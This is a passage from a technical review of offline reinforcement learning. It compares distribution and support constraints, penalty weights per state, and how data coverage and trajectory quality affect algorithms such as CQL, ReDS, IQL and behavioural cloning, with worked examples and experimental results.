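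| Good share p | KL(π‖μ): ln((1 − p)/p) | CQL-style ratio: (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)) | KL(μ‖π): 2(1 − 2p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 19 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 1.96 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 | 2.0 |
| 0% | No finite gap | No finite gap | 2.0 |

Under the ratio penalty, a fivefold fall in the share of good actions requires a roughly fivefold smaller α. Under the reversed KL, the share hardly matters once good actions are rare. The last row shows the drawback of the reversed KL, which is that the policy can also favour an action absent from the data if its estimated value is high enough. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this solution can put probability on options that the reference policy never takes.

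### Squared error and the action nobody took

With continuous actions, a penalty can also pull the policy to a place where there is no data. TD3+BC, the algorithm that adds a cloning term to value maximisation, charges the squared distance between the policy's single action and the recorded one. Suppose 95 per cent of the recorded actions are −1 and 5 per cent are +1. For a policy that outputs x, the average charge is

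0.95(x + 1)² + 0.05(x − 1)² = (x + 0.9)² + 0.19

The penalty is smallest at x = −0.9, an action that does not appear in the data. If −1 and +1 mean steering left and right around an obstacle, −0.9 may be harmless. But suppose the learned value rises linearly from 0 at −1 to 1 at +1, because the network has no data in between. Maximising λQ(x) minus the penalty, where λ is the weight on value, then gives x = −0.9 + λ/4. At λ = 3.6, the policy chooses x = 0 and steers into the obstacle.

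Xiao and colleagues note that this squared-error term is equivalent to a KL penalty for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) policy. A single bell curve cannot have peaks at both −1 and +1. The share of good data again has little effect once it is small. The penalty for +1 exceeds the penalty for −1 by 3.60 when the share is 5 per cent, by 3.92 when it is 1 per cent and by 4 when +1 never appears in the data.

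### When frequency drops out

A support constraint avoids this trade-off between value and frequency. Mao and colleagues define the support as the set of actions with μ(a) > ε, where ε is a small threshold, and let the learner choose the highest-valued action in that set. In the two-action state, the learner always takes the good action, whether that action's share of the data is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, as long as ε is smaller than that share.

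Xiao and colleagues use a softer version. They subtract ln μ(a) inside the exponential, which cancels the frequency in front of it:

π(a) ∝ μ(a) exp( Q(a)/α − ln μ(a) ) = exp( Q(a)/α )

for every action in the data, with zero probability for the rest. At α = 1 the good action gets a probability of 0.73 at any share above zero, compared with 0.125 under the KL penalty at 5 per cent. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect the two solutions by raising μ(a) to an adjustable power κ. A power of 0 gives the support constraint and a power of 1 gives the KL penalty. At κ = 0.5 and α = 1, the good action's probability is 0.38. Larger powers move the policy further towards common actions.

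The influence of frequency is hard to remove completely in practice. The threshold still admits or excludes each action by its frequency, so ε = 0.02 admits an action with a 5 per cent share and excludes one with a 1 per cent share. The algorithm also has to estimate μ, which Mao and colleagues consider difficult for high-dimensional data with several distinct modes of behaviour. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for no penalty inside the support and a fixed one outside it. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from a minimum data density in every state, but finds that impractical and uses a penalty based on average density, which again favours common actions.

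Using only recorded actions is not enough either. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does so, but Xiao and colleagues point out that its value estimates depend on action frequencies as well as on support. In the two-action state, its asymmetric regression gives a state value of

0.05τ / ( 0.05τ + 0.95(1 − τ) )

where τ sets the asymmetry. The best recorded action is worth 1, but the estimate is 0.11 at τ = 0.7 and 0.32 at τ = 0.9. It reaches 0.84 only at τ = 0.99, where a few lucky outcomes can dominate the regression. Earlier states then inherit the low estimate.

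### Why α cannot simply be small

All these examples use correct values, and with correct values a tiny α would always be best. Real value estimates contain errors, which tend to be largest for rare actions. Suppose a log has 1,000 samples from one state: 949 of the bad action, 50 of the good one and a single sample of a third action. The third action is truly worth 0, but the learner estimates its value at 1.5. The estimates for the other two are correct. The KL solution then gives:

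| α | Probability of good action | Probability of overrated action | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.669 | 0.099 | 0.669 |
| 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.748 | 0.252 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The good action beats the bad one when α is below 0.34 and beats the overrated one when α is above 0.5/ln(50), or about 0.13, so a useful α lies between these limits. If the log instead has 10 good samples and 989 bad ones, both limits are close to 0.217 and the useful range almost disappears.

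With enough data, the learner can safely use a much weaker penalty. If the log grows a hundredfold in the same proportions, and the error shrinks with the square root of the count, the estimate for the overrated action falls from 1.5 to 0.15, and that action can no longer beat the good one at any α.

A support constraint has the same weakness if its threshold allows the overrated action, because the policy then picks that action outright. Han and colleagues warn that weak constraints also bring back extrapolation error.

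The same α also applies in every state. Singh and colleagues give the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in very different ways. Suppose that at the light, stopping is worth 0.5 and makes up 99.9 per cent of the data, and the learner wrongly estimates the value of driving on as 3.0. Stopping remains the more likely action only if α exceeds 2.5/ln(999), or about 0.36. If merging resembles the original two-action state, the good merge needs α below 0.34, so no single value works for both.

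Singh and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off. They measure how unevenly the learned policy departs from the data across states, giving more weight to states that the data seldom covers. When this unevenness is large, a larger α is needed to guarantee that the learned policy does not perform much worse than the behaviour policy, but this also lowers the limit on how much it can improve. To approximate a support constraint instead, they reweight the behaviour policy separately in each state.

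### What a single state leaves out

The two-action calculation assumes Q is known, but some methods weight trajectories by their recorded returns, which include luck. Hong and colleagues describe one action that always returns 0.6 and another that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Keeping only returns above 0.8 selects only the second action's lucky outcomes, so the kept data has an average return of 1, although the action's expected return is 0.5. Exponential weights have a similar bias. At α = 0.1, exp(return/α) averages about 11,000 for the random action and 403 for the steady one, so the worse action gets 27 times the weight when both are equally common.

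A single-state example also leaves out how the choices in a longer task affect one another. Take a task with ten decisions, each worth 1 if made well, and a log in which 5 per cent of trajectories make all ten well and the rest make all ten badly. If both groups pass through the same states, the KL solution at α = 0.25 chooses well with probability 0.742 each time. Its average return is 7.4, but it makes all ten decisions well in only 5 per cent of attempts. Now suppose the first decision separates the groups, so that they pass through different states afterwards. The data on the good path then contains only good actions, and the first decision determines all ten rewards. The difference in value between choosing well and choosing badly at that decision is 10 instead of 1, so the policy makes all ten decisions well almost every time, with the same α and the same 5 per cent of good trajectories.

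## Experiments in which good actions lie in rarely visited states

If a robot reaches the end of a task only when it acts well, the dataset has few records of the end, but those records contain the robot's best actions. Jiang and colleagues built datasets with this state skew and increased it by raising the exponent η. To do well, a learner must depart from the data early in the task, where most recorded actions are poor, and follow it closely later. Most offline RL algorithms apply the same penalty weight α in both stages.

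### Two mazes that defeat a single penalty

Jiang and colleagues first used a small grid maze of four rooms joined by one-cell openings. The agent can move in four directions and receives a reward of 10 at the goal in the last room and 0 elsewhere. A controller programmed with the route collected the data, but its chance of making the correct move rose from 10 per cent to 100 per cent on the way to the goal. It therefore wandered through the first room, visiting some cells far more than 30 times, and produced little data in the last room. Some cells have no data.

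They trained conservative Q-learning (CQL) on this data with two penalty weights. At α = 20, the learned policy handled the last room but failed in the first, because CQL applies a penalty of α(π/μ − 1). Where the controller moves correctly 10 per cent of the time, a policy that always moves correctly has a ratio π/μ of 10 and a penalty of 9α. In the last room, the controller nearly always moves correctly, so the ratio is close to 1 and the penalty almost disappears. The strong penalty therefore kept the policy close to the controller even in the first room, where the controller wandered.

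At α = 5 the policy got out of the first room, because it could combine useful moves from different trajectories, but it failed in the last room. Each cell there has few records, so the value estimates for less common moves are unreliable, and a weak penalty lets the policy choose an overestimated move. That move can take the agent into a cell without data, where all four moves have the same estimated value and the policy has no basis for choosing.

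Jiang and colleagues show only these two settings, so an intermediate α might have worked. The rooms in their maze also differ in both the number of visits and the mixture of actions. A maze from Singh and colleagues helps with both problems. Their behaviour policies visit all parts of a 24 × 16 grid about equally often. In narrow hallways the policies always move towards the goal, but in wide rooms they choose the direction away from it 80 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues call such data *heteroskedastic*, meaning that the variety of recorded actions differs between states.

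CQL did not reach the goal at any α tested. Strong penalties left the agent stuck in the rooms, and weak ones let it hit the hallway walls. A single penalty strength can therefore fail even when the data covers all states equally, if the right distance between the policy and the data varies enough from state to state. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with above-average estimated value, also failed to reach the goal.

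### Fewer records near the goal

Jiang and colleagues ran a harder test on AntMaze, which is part of D4RL, a widely used collection of offline RL tasks and datasets. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and receives a reward only at a target. The data came from a controller that walked almost perfectly and always started in the same area, but its destination varied and was rarely the target used in testing. In the poor trajectories, the robot therefore walks well but goes to the wrong place.

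The new datasets have less and less data around the target, while the start region always holds between 83,000 and 105,000 transitions.

| Version | Transitions near the target, medium maze | Transitions near the target, large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Easy | 800 | 4,000 |
| Medium | 300 | 800 |
| Hard | 90 | 350 |
| Hard+ | 21 | 100 |

In the medium maze, CQL's score fell from about 60 on the Easy data to 20 on the Hard data, and TD3+BC's fell from 20 to 0. Every method failed on Hard+.

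These results don't show whether performance depends on the share of target transitions in the data or on their number. Jiang and colleagues give the size of each dataset as one million transitions. (One of their tables lists the size as 100,000, but its counts for the start and centre of the maze add up to more than that.) Because the total is fixed, the number and share fall together. From Easy to Hard in the medium maze, the number of target transitions falls from 800 to 90 and their share from 0.08 to 0.009 per cent. The failure on Hard+ could be due to a shortage of examples.

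Jiang and colleagues suspected that uniform sampling also played a part. In the Medium version of the medium maze, a batch of 256 transitions, the size used in their TD3+BC runs, contains about 21 from the start region, but a transition from the target region appears only once every 13 batches. Since value estimates spread backwards from the target, a poor estimate there affects the estimates for all earlier states.

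To check this, they tracked the temporal-difference (TD) error of 500 state-action pairs near the start and 500 near the target. The TD error is the gap between the current value estimate and the value the update moves it towards. It was larger near the target. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they rescaled the AntMaze reward to jump from −5 to 5 at the target, and errors would tend to be larger around such a jump even if the network trained equally on both regions.

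### Prioritised replay made the results worse

An obvious remedy is to sample the neglected transitions more often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a popular way to do this in online learning, where the agent keeps collecting data. As *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes it, the algorithm samples each transition with a probability proportional to its TD error, raised to a power that makes the probabilities less extreme. It then gives the over-sampled transitions smaller weights in the update to correct the resulting bias.

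When Jiang and colleagues added prioritised replay to CQL in the medium maze, performance dropped on the Easy, Medium and Hard datasets. It did not drop on Hard+, where plain CQL had already failed.

They attribute the drop to a second distribution shift. Sampling by TD error changes how often the learner sees each action, which in effect changes the behaviour policy that CQL stays close to. As the TD errors change during training, this effective policy moves away from the policy that collected the data. An offline learner cannot collect new data to correct the resulting mistakes. *ROER* (2024) raises a related concern, that a mismatch between the stored data and the current policy can make the TD errors themselves wrong. A large error may then mark an unreliable estimate, and sampling that transition more often trains the network on a bad target.

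Jiang and colleagues did not test their explanation separately, and whether it holds depends on how the bias correction works. If a transition is sampled ten times as often but given a tenth of the weight each time, the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. The effective behaviour policy shifts only when the correction is partial or absent.

Other ways of choosing what to oversample may still help. *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL* (2023) sets priorities so that the resampled data represents a behaviour policy with a provably higher expected return than the original. In autonomous driving, *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues that non-uniform sampling is essential for learning rare events, even from a high-quality expert dataset.

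### Adding similar states from other data

Jiang and colleagues' own method, retrieval-based CQL, gives the policy and value networks more information about each state. It needs an auxiliary dataset of states from the same environment or related ones. For each state in training, the algorithm finds the ten most similar states in that dataset, averages them and appends the average to the original state. Both networks receive this longer input, and training otherwise follows CQL, with the same sampling and penalty. The algorithm also does this lookup at every step when the policy acts.

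Retrieval-based CQL had the best final score on 10 of 12 tasks, not counting Hard+. In AntMaze its performance did not drop between Easy and Medium, and its lead over CQL widened as the skew increased. The other tasks used two simulated walking robots, with data that was 95, 97 or 99 per cent random. On these tasks it beat CQL and TD3+BC at 95 and 97 per cent.

The comparison does not show why retrieval helps. The method uses states from an extra dataset that CQL does not use, so part of the gain may come from the additional data. It also does not directly address either cause Jiang and colleagues identified, since α is still the same in every state and sampling is still uniform. Averaging neighbours may make the network's inputs for rare states more like those for common ones, which would help it generalise. In their workshop paper, Jiang and colleagues tested only low-dimensional states,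 not images, and listed the search's heavy processor load as a limitation.

### Measuring how unevenly a policy departs from the data

To make the trade-off behind a single α precise, Singh and colleagues start from the distance that CQL implicitly penalises in a state s:

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

Here μ(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. D(s) is 0 for a policy that copies the data and 19 for one that always takes an action with a 5 per cent share. Writing μ(s) for the state's own share of the data, they define *differential concentrability* as

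C_diff = E[ ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )² ]

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those the learned policy visits.

Suppose a policy spends half its time in a hallway and half in a room, and the data covers both equally. If the policy copies the behaviour in the data in the hallway, but in the room always takes an action that makes up only 5 per cent of the data there, C_diff is 19. If it always takes such an action in both places, C_diff is 0. Ordinary concentrability is 20 in both cases, because it depends only on the worst-covered state-action pair.

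Jiang and colleagues adapt the measure to state skew by always drawing s₁ from well-covered states and s₂ from poorly covered ones. Suppose one state has 99 per cent of the data and another has 1 per cent. If D is 1 in both, their version gives about 81. Reducing D to 0.01 in the rare state brings the value almost to zero. Under this measure, a policy is even if it departs from the data in proportion to how well the data covers each state.

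The theorem from Singh and colleagues limits how much a policy trained with a distribution constraint can improve on the behaviour policy. It allows the learned policy to fall short of the behaviour policy's return by at most ζ. With high probability, the improvement is then no more than the largest value of h(α)/(1 − γ)² among those α that satisfy

c √(C_diff/N) / (1 − γ)² − α E[D(s)] / (1 − γ) ≤ ζ

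N is the number of transitions, h is a function that falls as α rises, and c contains constants and a logarithmic factor. A large C_diff therefore rules out small values of α, and larger values allow little improvement.

More data weakens this conflict. If the log grows a hundredfold and the proportions stay the same, the first term shrinks tenfold for the same policy, so a smaller α can be enough. The theorem is also a worst-case argument, because its condition comes from an earlier guarantee that puts an upper bound on the possible loss. An α that violates the condition may still be safe on a particular task.

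### How ReDS loosens the constraint

Singh and colleagues change the distribution to which the penalty applies, instead of using a separate α for every state. If the algorithm could compare the learned policy with any reweighting of the behaviour policy, a policy that uses only recorded actions would match some reweighting exactly and incur no penalty. Actions missing from the data would still be penalised, because no reweighting can give them a positive probability. A distribution constraint against a freely reweighted behaviour policy therefore becomes a support constraint.

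Their practical method, ReDS (reweighting distribution constraints to support), only approximates this. CQL raises the values of all recorded actions, including common bad ones. To counter this, ReDS trains an additional distribution ρ that imitates recorded actions but weights each one by exp(−A/τ). A is the action's *advantage*, its estimated value minus the state's average, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. ρ therefore concentrates on actions that are common in the data and have low estimated values. The algorithm then lowers values under an equal mixture of the policy and ρ, so the update in a simple table of values becomes

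Q(s, a) ← usual target − α [ (π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2μ(a|s)) − 1 ]

If a good action makes up 5 per cent of the data in a state and a bad one 95 per cent, and the policy always takes the good action, CQL lowers the good action's value by 19α and raises the bad one's by α, a combined shift of 20α towards the bad action. With advantages of 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad one, and τ = 0.3, ρ puts more than 99 per cent of its weight on the bad action. ReDS then lowers the good action's value by about 9α and raises the bad one's by about 0.5α. This combined shift is about half as large, close to what CQL would give with half the α. A true support constraint would remove the shift.

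ReDS has a stronger effect where the recorded actions are more varied. If the worst action makes up only 10 per cent of the recorded actions and ρ puts nearly all its weight on it, ReDS lowers that action's value by 4α, while CQL would raise it by α.

In the maze of hallways and rooms, ReDS reached the goal in 80 per cent of attempts. CQL failed there at every α, so a weaker overall penalty cannot fully explain ReDS's success. The weaker penalty may matter more in the Atari video games that Singh and colleagues also used. CQL did better in those games at α = 0.1 than at 0.2, and ReDS beat CQL at the same α, so part of ReDS's lead could come from its halved penalty.

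Singh and colleagues also made four new AntMaze datasets. The noisy datasets add random disturbances to the recorded actions, whose strength depends on the robot's position in the maze. The biased datasets also push the actions strongly in a direction that changes with position. As a practical measure of unevenness, Singh and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of D(s) across states for a policy trained with CQL. It was 18 for the noisy data, 9 for the biased data and 2 for the standard D4RL versions.

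| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS clearly led on the two noisier datasets, barely led on the medium biased one, and scored lower than CQL on the large biased one. BEAR and EDAC, two older methods that Singh and colleagues classify as support constraints, scored 0 on all four datasets, so loosening the constraint is not enough without a reliable way to train the policy. Scores are averages of three runs. Singh and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by testing it in the maze, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. They also tuned τ for ReDS but took CQL's settings from the standard AntMaze tasks.

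The gains followed the same pattern in tasks where a robot arm acts from camera images. In a pick-and-place task, the scripted policies that produced the data grasped objects fairly well but put them in the wrong place 85 per cent of the time. The success rate was 4 per cent for the behaviour policy, 6.5 per cent for CQL and 15.1 per cent for ReDS. In the hard version of a task that involved sorting objects into two bins, the standard deviation of D(s) was 59.6, and ReDS raised success from 6.1 to 23.1 per cent. In the easy version, the standard deviation was 7.9, and the two methods were practically equal at 31.2 and 31.4 per cent. The method later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in *ReDS* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2023).

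### When rare states hold poor actions

Jiang and colleagues advise staying close to the data in rarely visited states, which works only if the actions recorded there are expert ones. They designed their maze experiment so that this is true, but in real logs some states are rare because they follow a mistake.

Suppose the mug has tipped over in 20 records. In 18 of them the gripper closes on empty air, and in two it moves back and tries again. A strong penalty would make the policy close the gripper on air about 90 per cent of the time. A weak penalty would let the policy choose by estimated value, but its estimate for moving back would come from only two samples. With success scored as 0 or 1, the lower-confidence-bound formula with two actions and δ = 0.01 gives that estimate a penalty of 1.2, which is more than the range of the reward. Neither setting is reliable, so the learner needs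 either more data or a network that generalises correctly from similar states.

Visit counts alone cannot distinguish this state from a rare state near the goal. ReDS instead uses estimated advantages to decide which recorded actions to discourage. Its Atari datasets reverse the pattern in the four-room maze. Singh and colleagues took the early part of each game from later, better stages of an agent's training, and the late part from earlier, more erratic stages. ReDS still beat CQL in aggregate over ten games. Its weakness in thinly covered states is that it estimates advantages with its own value network, which may be least accurate there.

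*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) recommends that people who can still influence data collection aim for wide coverage, especially around the states an optimal policy would visit, even if the recorded actions are worse.

### Learning a penalty weight for each state

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that outputs a separate penalty weight for each state. The network lowers the weight where recorded actions are close to the learned policy's action and raises it where they are far away. For TD3+BC, "close" means within n × 0.1 of the policy's action, and n grows during training, so the constraint gradually loosens.

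Used alone, this rule can tighten the constraint in the wrong places. If 95 per cent of recorded actions in a state are −1, 5 per cent are +1 and the policy correctly selects +1, most recorded actions are far from the policy's action and the weight rises. Luo and colleagues observed poor results on low-quality datasets for this reason, so they apply the constraint only to a selected part of the data. When trajectories are of similar quality, they select those with high returns. When quality varies widely, selecting by return can leave many states without a constraint, and performance fell sharply in their tests. For such datasets they first train implicit Q-learning (IQL) and keep the actions whose estimated value is above the state's average. In the example, this would keep only +1, and the weight would fall.

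Over six AntMaze datasets, the method raised the total score from 294 to 407 when added to CQL, and from 132 to 276 when added to TD3+BC. Over twelve datasets of simulated running and hopping, the total rose from 1,030 to 1,139 with CQL and from 1,001 to 1,117 with TD3+BC. Scores changed little on most expert datasets. In a separate comparison, weights learned for each state worked better than one fixed weight for all states.

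All of these scores come from the standard D4RL datasets. Singh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of D(s) of only 2 in the AntMaze versions. The scores support learned penalty weights as a general improvement, but they do not test the case where the only good actions lie in a few dozen transitions near the goal.

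## Experiments that compare coverage with trajectory quality

A noisy or even random policy can easily produce varied data. Several groups have tested whether a broad but poor dataset can train a better policy than a narrow, good one. It sometimes did, but only when the learner used the rewards and the poor data included the states a good policy visits.

### Two scores for a dataset

Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe each dataset with two numbers. *Trajectory quality* (TQ) is the average return of its trajectories, rescaled between two reference points:

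TQ = (average return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Data from a random policy therefore scores 0, and data from the best policy found by online training scores 1.

*State-action coverage* (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same task. The reference dataset contains everything an online learner recorded during training, which Schweighofer and colleagues assume is the most diverse data available.

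Adding poor data lowers TQ, which depends on the share of good data, but it cannot lower the count of distinct pairs, which includes every pair that appears in the log at least once. If a policy that always fails scores 0 and one that always succeeds scores 1, the original mug log has a TQ of 0.05. Another 9,900 failures would lower its TQ to 0.0005 without reducing the number of distinct pairs.

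Each score also misses one kind of skew. A log in which half the returns are 1 and half are 0 has the same TQ as one in which every return is 0.5, although only the first contains excellent behaviour. SACo ignores how often each pair appears. For example, two logs of 1,000 transitions can each contain 100 distinct pairs, with every pair appearing ten times in the first log, and one pair appearing 901 times and the others once each in the second. The logs have the same SACo, but the effective number of pairs, measured by the exponential of the entropy, is 100 for the first and about 2.2 for the second. Schweighofer and colleagues also analysed their experiments with entropy estimates and found qualitatively similar results, so they kept the simpler count.

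### Which algorithms depend on which score

The experiments used six small, deterministic tasks, including simple control problems, grid mazes and miniature Atari games. Data for each task came from five sources: a random policy, an expert, an expert that acted randomly 20 per cent of the time, a mixture of 80 per cent random and 20 per cent expert data, and the whole training history of an online learner. Repeating the collection five times gave 150 datasets. Training nine algorithms five times on every dataset produced 6,750 policies.

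Behavioural cloning (BC) did well only when TQ was high, and was then competitive with the best offline RL algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and two variants, which learn values without pessimism or constraints, needed high SACo to do well. This fits the earlier account of extrapolation error, since broad data leaves fewer untried actions whose values the network can overestimate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and two other algorithms that keep the policy close to the data did well when either score was high or both were moderate. They beat the DQN family on average, especially on narrow, high-quality data.

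The five collection methods change quality and coverage together, so these results are correlations. Expert data was usually good and narrow, while random data was poor and broad. Schweighofer and colleagues also scored each run by its best policy during training, which they identified by testing policies in the task itself.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* by controlling how they generated data for two offline algorithms based on Q-learning. They found that high-entropy data, which spreads evenly over state-action pairs, suited offline learning, and that it was desirable for data to have both some coverage and some closeness to the optimal policy.

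They also give a game-theoretic motivation for even coverage. In a simple version, the person collecting the data does not know which state-action pairs the best policy will visit. If a task has 100 pairs and the data covers them equally, no policy can have a concentrability above 100. Any uneven dataset gives some pair less than 1 per cent of the data, and a policy that spends all its time there has a concentrability above 100. Even coverage therefore minimises the worst-case concentrability. A collector who knows roughly what good behaviour looks like can do much better by recording mostly that behaviour.

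### Noisy data against expert demonstrations

BC is the natural way to use a narrow set of expert demonstrations. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare it with offline RL in tasks where no trajectory's return exceeds 1, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. They write H for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With S states, N transitions and concentrability C* for the optimal policy, the upper bounds on the loss, without constants and logarithms, are

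BC: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

Offline RL: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

With purely expert data, C* is 1, so the first term of the BC bound disappears. No method can then improve on SH/N in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But with C* = 1.01 and a horizon of 100, the first term is 0.5, half the highest possible return, and more data from the same source does not reduce it. The bound for offline RL still falls to zero as N grows. C* can exceed 1 even if every recorded action is optimal, for example when a robot starts from different positions after deployment.

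Kumar and colleagues also describe tasks in which offline RL can do better on expert or near-expert data. A state is *non-critical* if many actions there are almost as good as the best one. A gripper far from the mug can approach it in many ways, and a wrong movement is easy to correct. The moment it closes around the handle is critical. Every state on a cliff edge is critical because any wrong step is fatal.

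In a non-critical state, a value learner only has to avoid clearly bad actions. In the simplified setting that Kumar and colleagues analyse, its probability of choosing a bad action falls exponentially with the amount of data, while BC's probability falls only in inverse proportion to it. They prove that one constrained algorithm has a bound no worse than BC's if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per H-step attempt. The proof assumes that every state-action pair appears often enough in the data, and that the data visits each state as often as the optimal policy would.

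Noisy demonstrations have another advantage, because they record what happens just off the expert's path, where a clone of the expert has no examples. A value learner can use them to learn which nearby actions lead back to it and which lead to failure. For this case, Kumar and colleagues require that every state-action pair on which the optimal policy spends at least b/H of its time makes up at least a share b of the data. With b = √H/N, their bound for offline RL grows with √H, while the bound for BC on the same amount of expert data grows with H.

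That result compares only how fast the bounds grow with the horizon. At this value of b, one term of the offline RL bound equals √H, which already exceeds the highest possible return of 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence that noisy data helps.

Kumar and colleagues compared BC on expert data with CQL on an equal amount of noisy data in three robot tasks with camera images. They obtained the noisy data using failed attempts by a noisy scripted expert. They also trained CQL on the expert data and tuned it without further trials in the task.

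| Task | BC, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns use the same basic algorithm, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the data. Replacing expert demonstrations with noisier ones raised success in the third task from 23.5 to 85.7 per cent. Tuning also mattered. Without it, CQL on the expert data succeeded in 22.8, 20.0 and 12.3 per cent of attempts, no clear improvement on BC.

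The advantage over BC was 59 percentage points in the first task, with a horizon of 40 steps, and 71 points in the third, with a horizon of 80 steps. This agrees with the theory, although the tasks also differ in what the robot must do. CQL trained on noisy data also beat a policy cloned from expert data across seven Atari games, where the horizon is 27,000 steps.

More varied starting positions had a smaller effect. In the medium AntMaze, they raised tuned CQL from 55.9 to 67.0 per cent and BC from 53.2 to 55.2 per cent. In the large maze, no average exceeded about 5 per cent, with or without the varied starts. In a separate grid maze, Kumar and colleagues mixed in data from a random policy, and offline RL's lead over BC grew as the share of random data increased.

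### Random schedules against good schedules

Unlike a noisy expert, a completely random policy may miss much of the route to the goal. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) tested random data on factory scheduling. Each job is a series of operations that must run in a fixed order, each on a machine. The aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last operation finishes. In the flexible version, some operations can run on any of several machines. At every step the policy assigns one available operation to one free machine.

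They generated 500 training problems of each size and built four datasets of schedules for them. The first contains 16 schedules per problem, each from a different combination of simple dispatching rules, such as choosing the job with the most work remaining and the machine that would process it fastest. The second contains 200 schedules per problem from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good schedules. The third contains 100 per problem from a policy that chose every assignment at random. The fourth combines the first two.

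The learner, Conservative Discrete Quantile Actor-Critic (CDQAC), adds CQL's penalty to a network that predicts a distribution of returns for each assignment. It updates the policy once for every four updates of that network, so that early errors in the network's predictions affect the policy less. In the next table, a *gap* is the percentage by which a makespan exceeds that of the best known or reference schedule. TQ is scaled from the worst to the best schedule observed for each problem, and SACo is measured relative to the dispatching rules.

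| Training data | Best heuristic gap | TQ | SACo | CDQAC gap, one schedule | CDQAC gap, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.13 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 12.34 | 6.57 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.74 | 0.89 | 2.96 | 13.06 | 6.43 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 6.74 | 0.81 | 3.96 | 11.31 | 5.87 |
| Random | 28.16 | 0.58 | 7.70 | 10.68 | 5.86 |

The best random schedules had an average gap of 28.16 per cent, yet the policy trained on random data achieved 10.68 per cent with a single schedule, so it cannot simply have copied a recorded schedule. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the gain to stitching, since a poor schedule can still contain a good sequence of assignments.

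They suggest that random data also makes pessimism more accurate. The genetic algorithm's schedules resemble one another, so a learner often cannot distinguish bad alternative assignments from those merely absent from the data. Random schedules show the consequences of many alternatives, including bad ones.

When CDQAC generated a single schedule, the gap was 2.4 percentage points smaller with random data than with data from the genetic algorithm. When it generated 100 schedules and kept the best, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, and random data did no better than the combined dataset. Across the four training runs, the standard deviation of the single-schedule gap was 2.1 points for the genetic algorithm's data and 0.5 for random data.

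Not every algorithm did better with random data. BC's smallest single-schedule gap was 13.9 per cent, on the genetic algorithm's schedules, compared with 21.9 per cent on random schedules. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which evaluates only recorded actions, also did slightly worse on random data, with a gap of 21.3 per cent against 20.7. By contrast, the gap for an earlier scheduling method with a CQL penalty fell from 21.0 to 16.9 per cent when random data replaced the genetic algorithm's.

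### Separating coverage from the number of schedules

The datasets differ in size as well as coverage. The random dataset has half as many schedules as the genetic algorithm's, so having more data cannot explain its better result. But it has six times as many as the dispatching rules' dataset, so any difference between those two could come from coverage, size or both.

Van Remmerden and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting the dispatching rules take a random action at some decisions. The resulting dataset had 100 schedules per problem, the same size as the random dataset. Its TQ was higher than the random dataset's, but its SACo was lower.

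| Training data | TQ | SACo | CDQAC gap, one schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 schedules, 10% random decisions | 0.64 | 6.82 | 10.97 |
| 100 schedules, 20% random decisions | 0.63 | 7.37 | 10.87 |
| 100 schedules, all decisions random | 0.58 | 7.70 | 10.68 |

Performance improved with coverage, but the differences were small. Only the dataset with 10 per cent random decisions gave significantly worse performance than the fully random one (p = 0.006), so most of the benefit was available without making every decision at random.

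Van Remmerden and colleagues got the smallest single-schedule gap of all eight datasets by keeping the good schedules and adding variety. They added 50 noisy schedules per problem, with 20 per cent of decisions made at random, to the genetic algorithm's 200, and the gap fell from 13.06 to 10.45 per cent. The smaller gap did not differ significantly from the gap with random data (p = 0.209).

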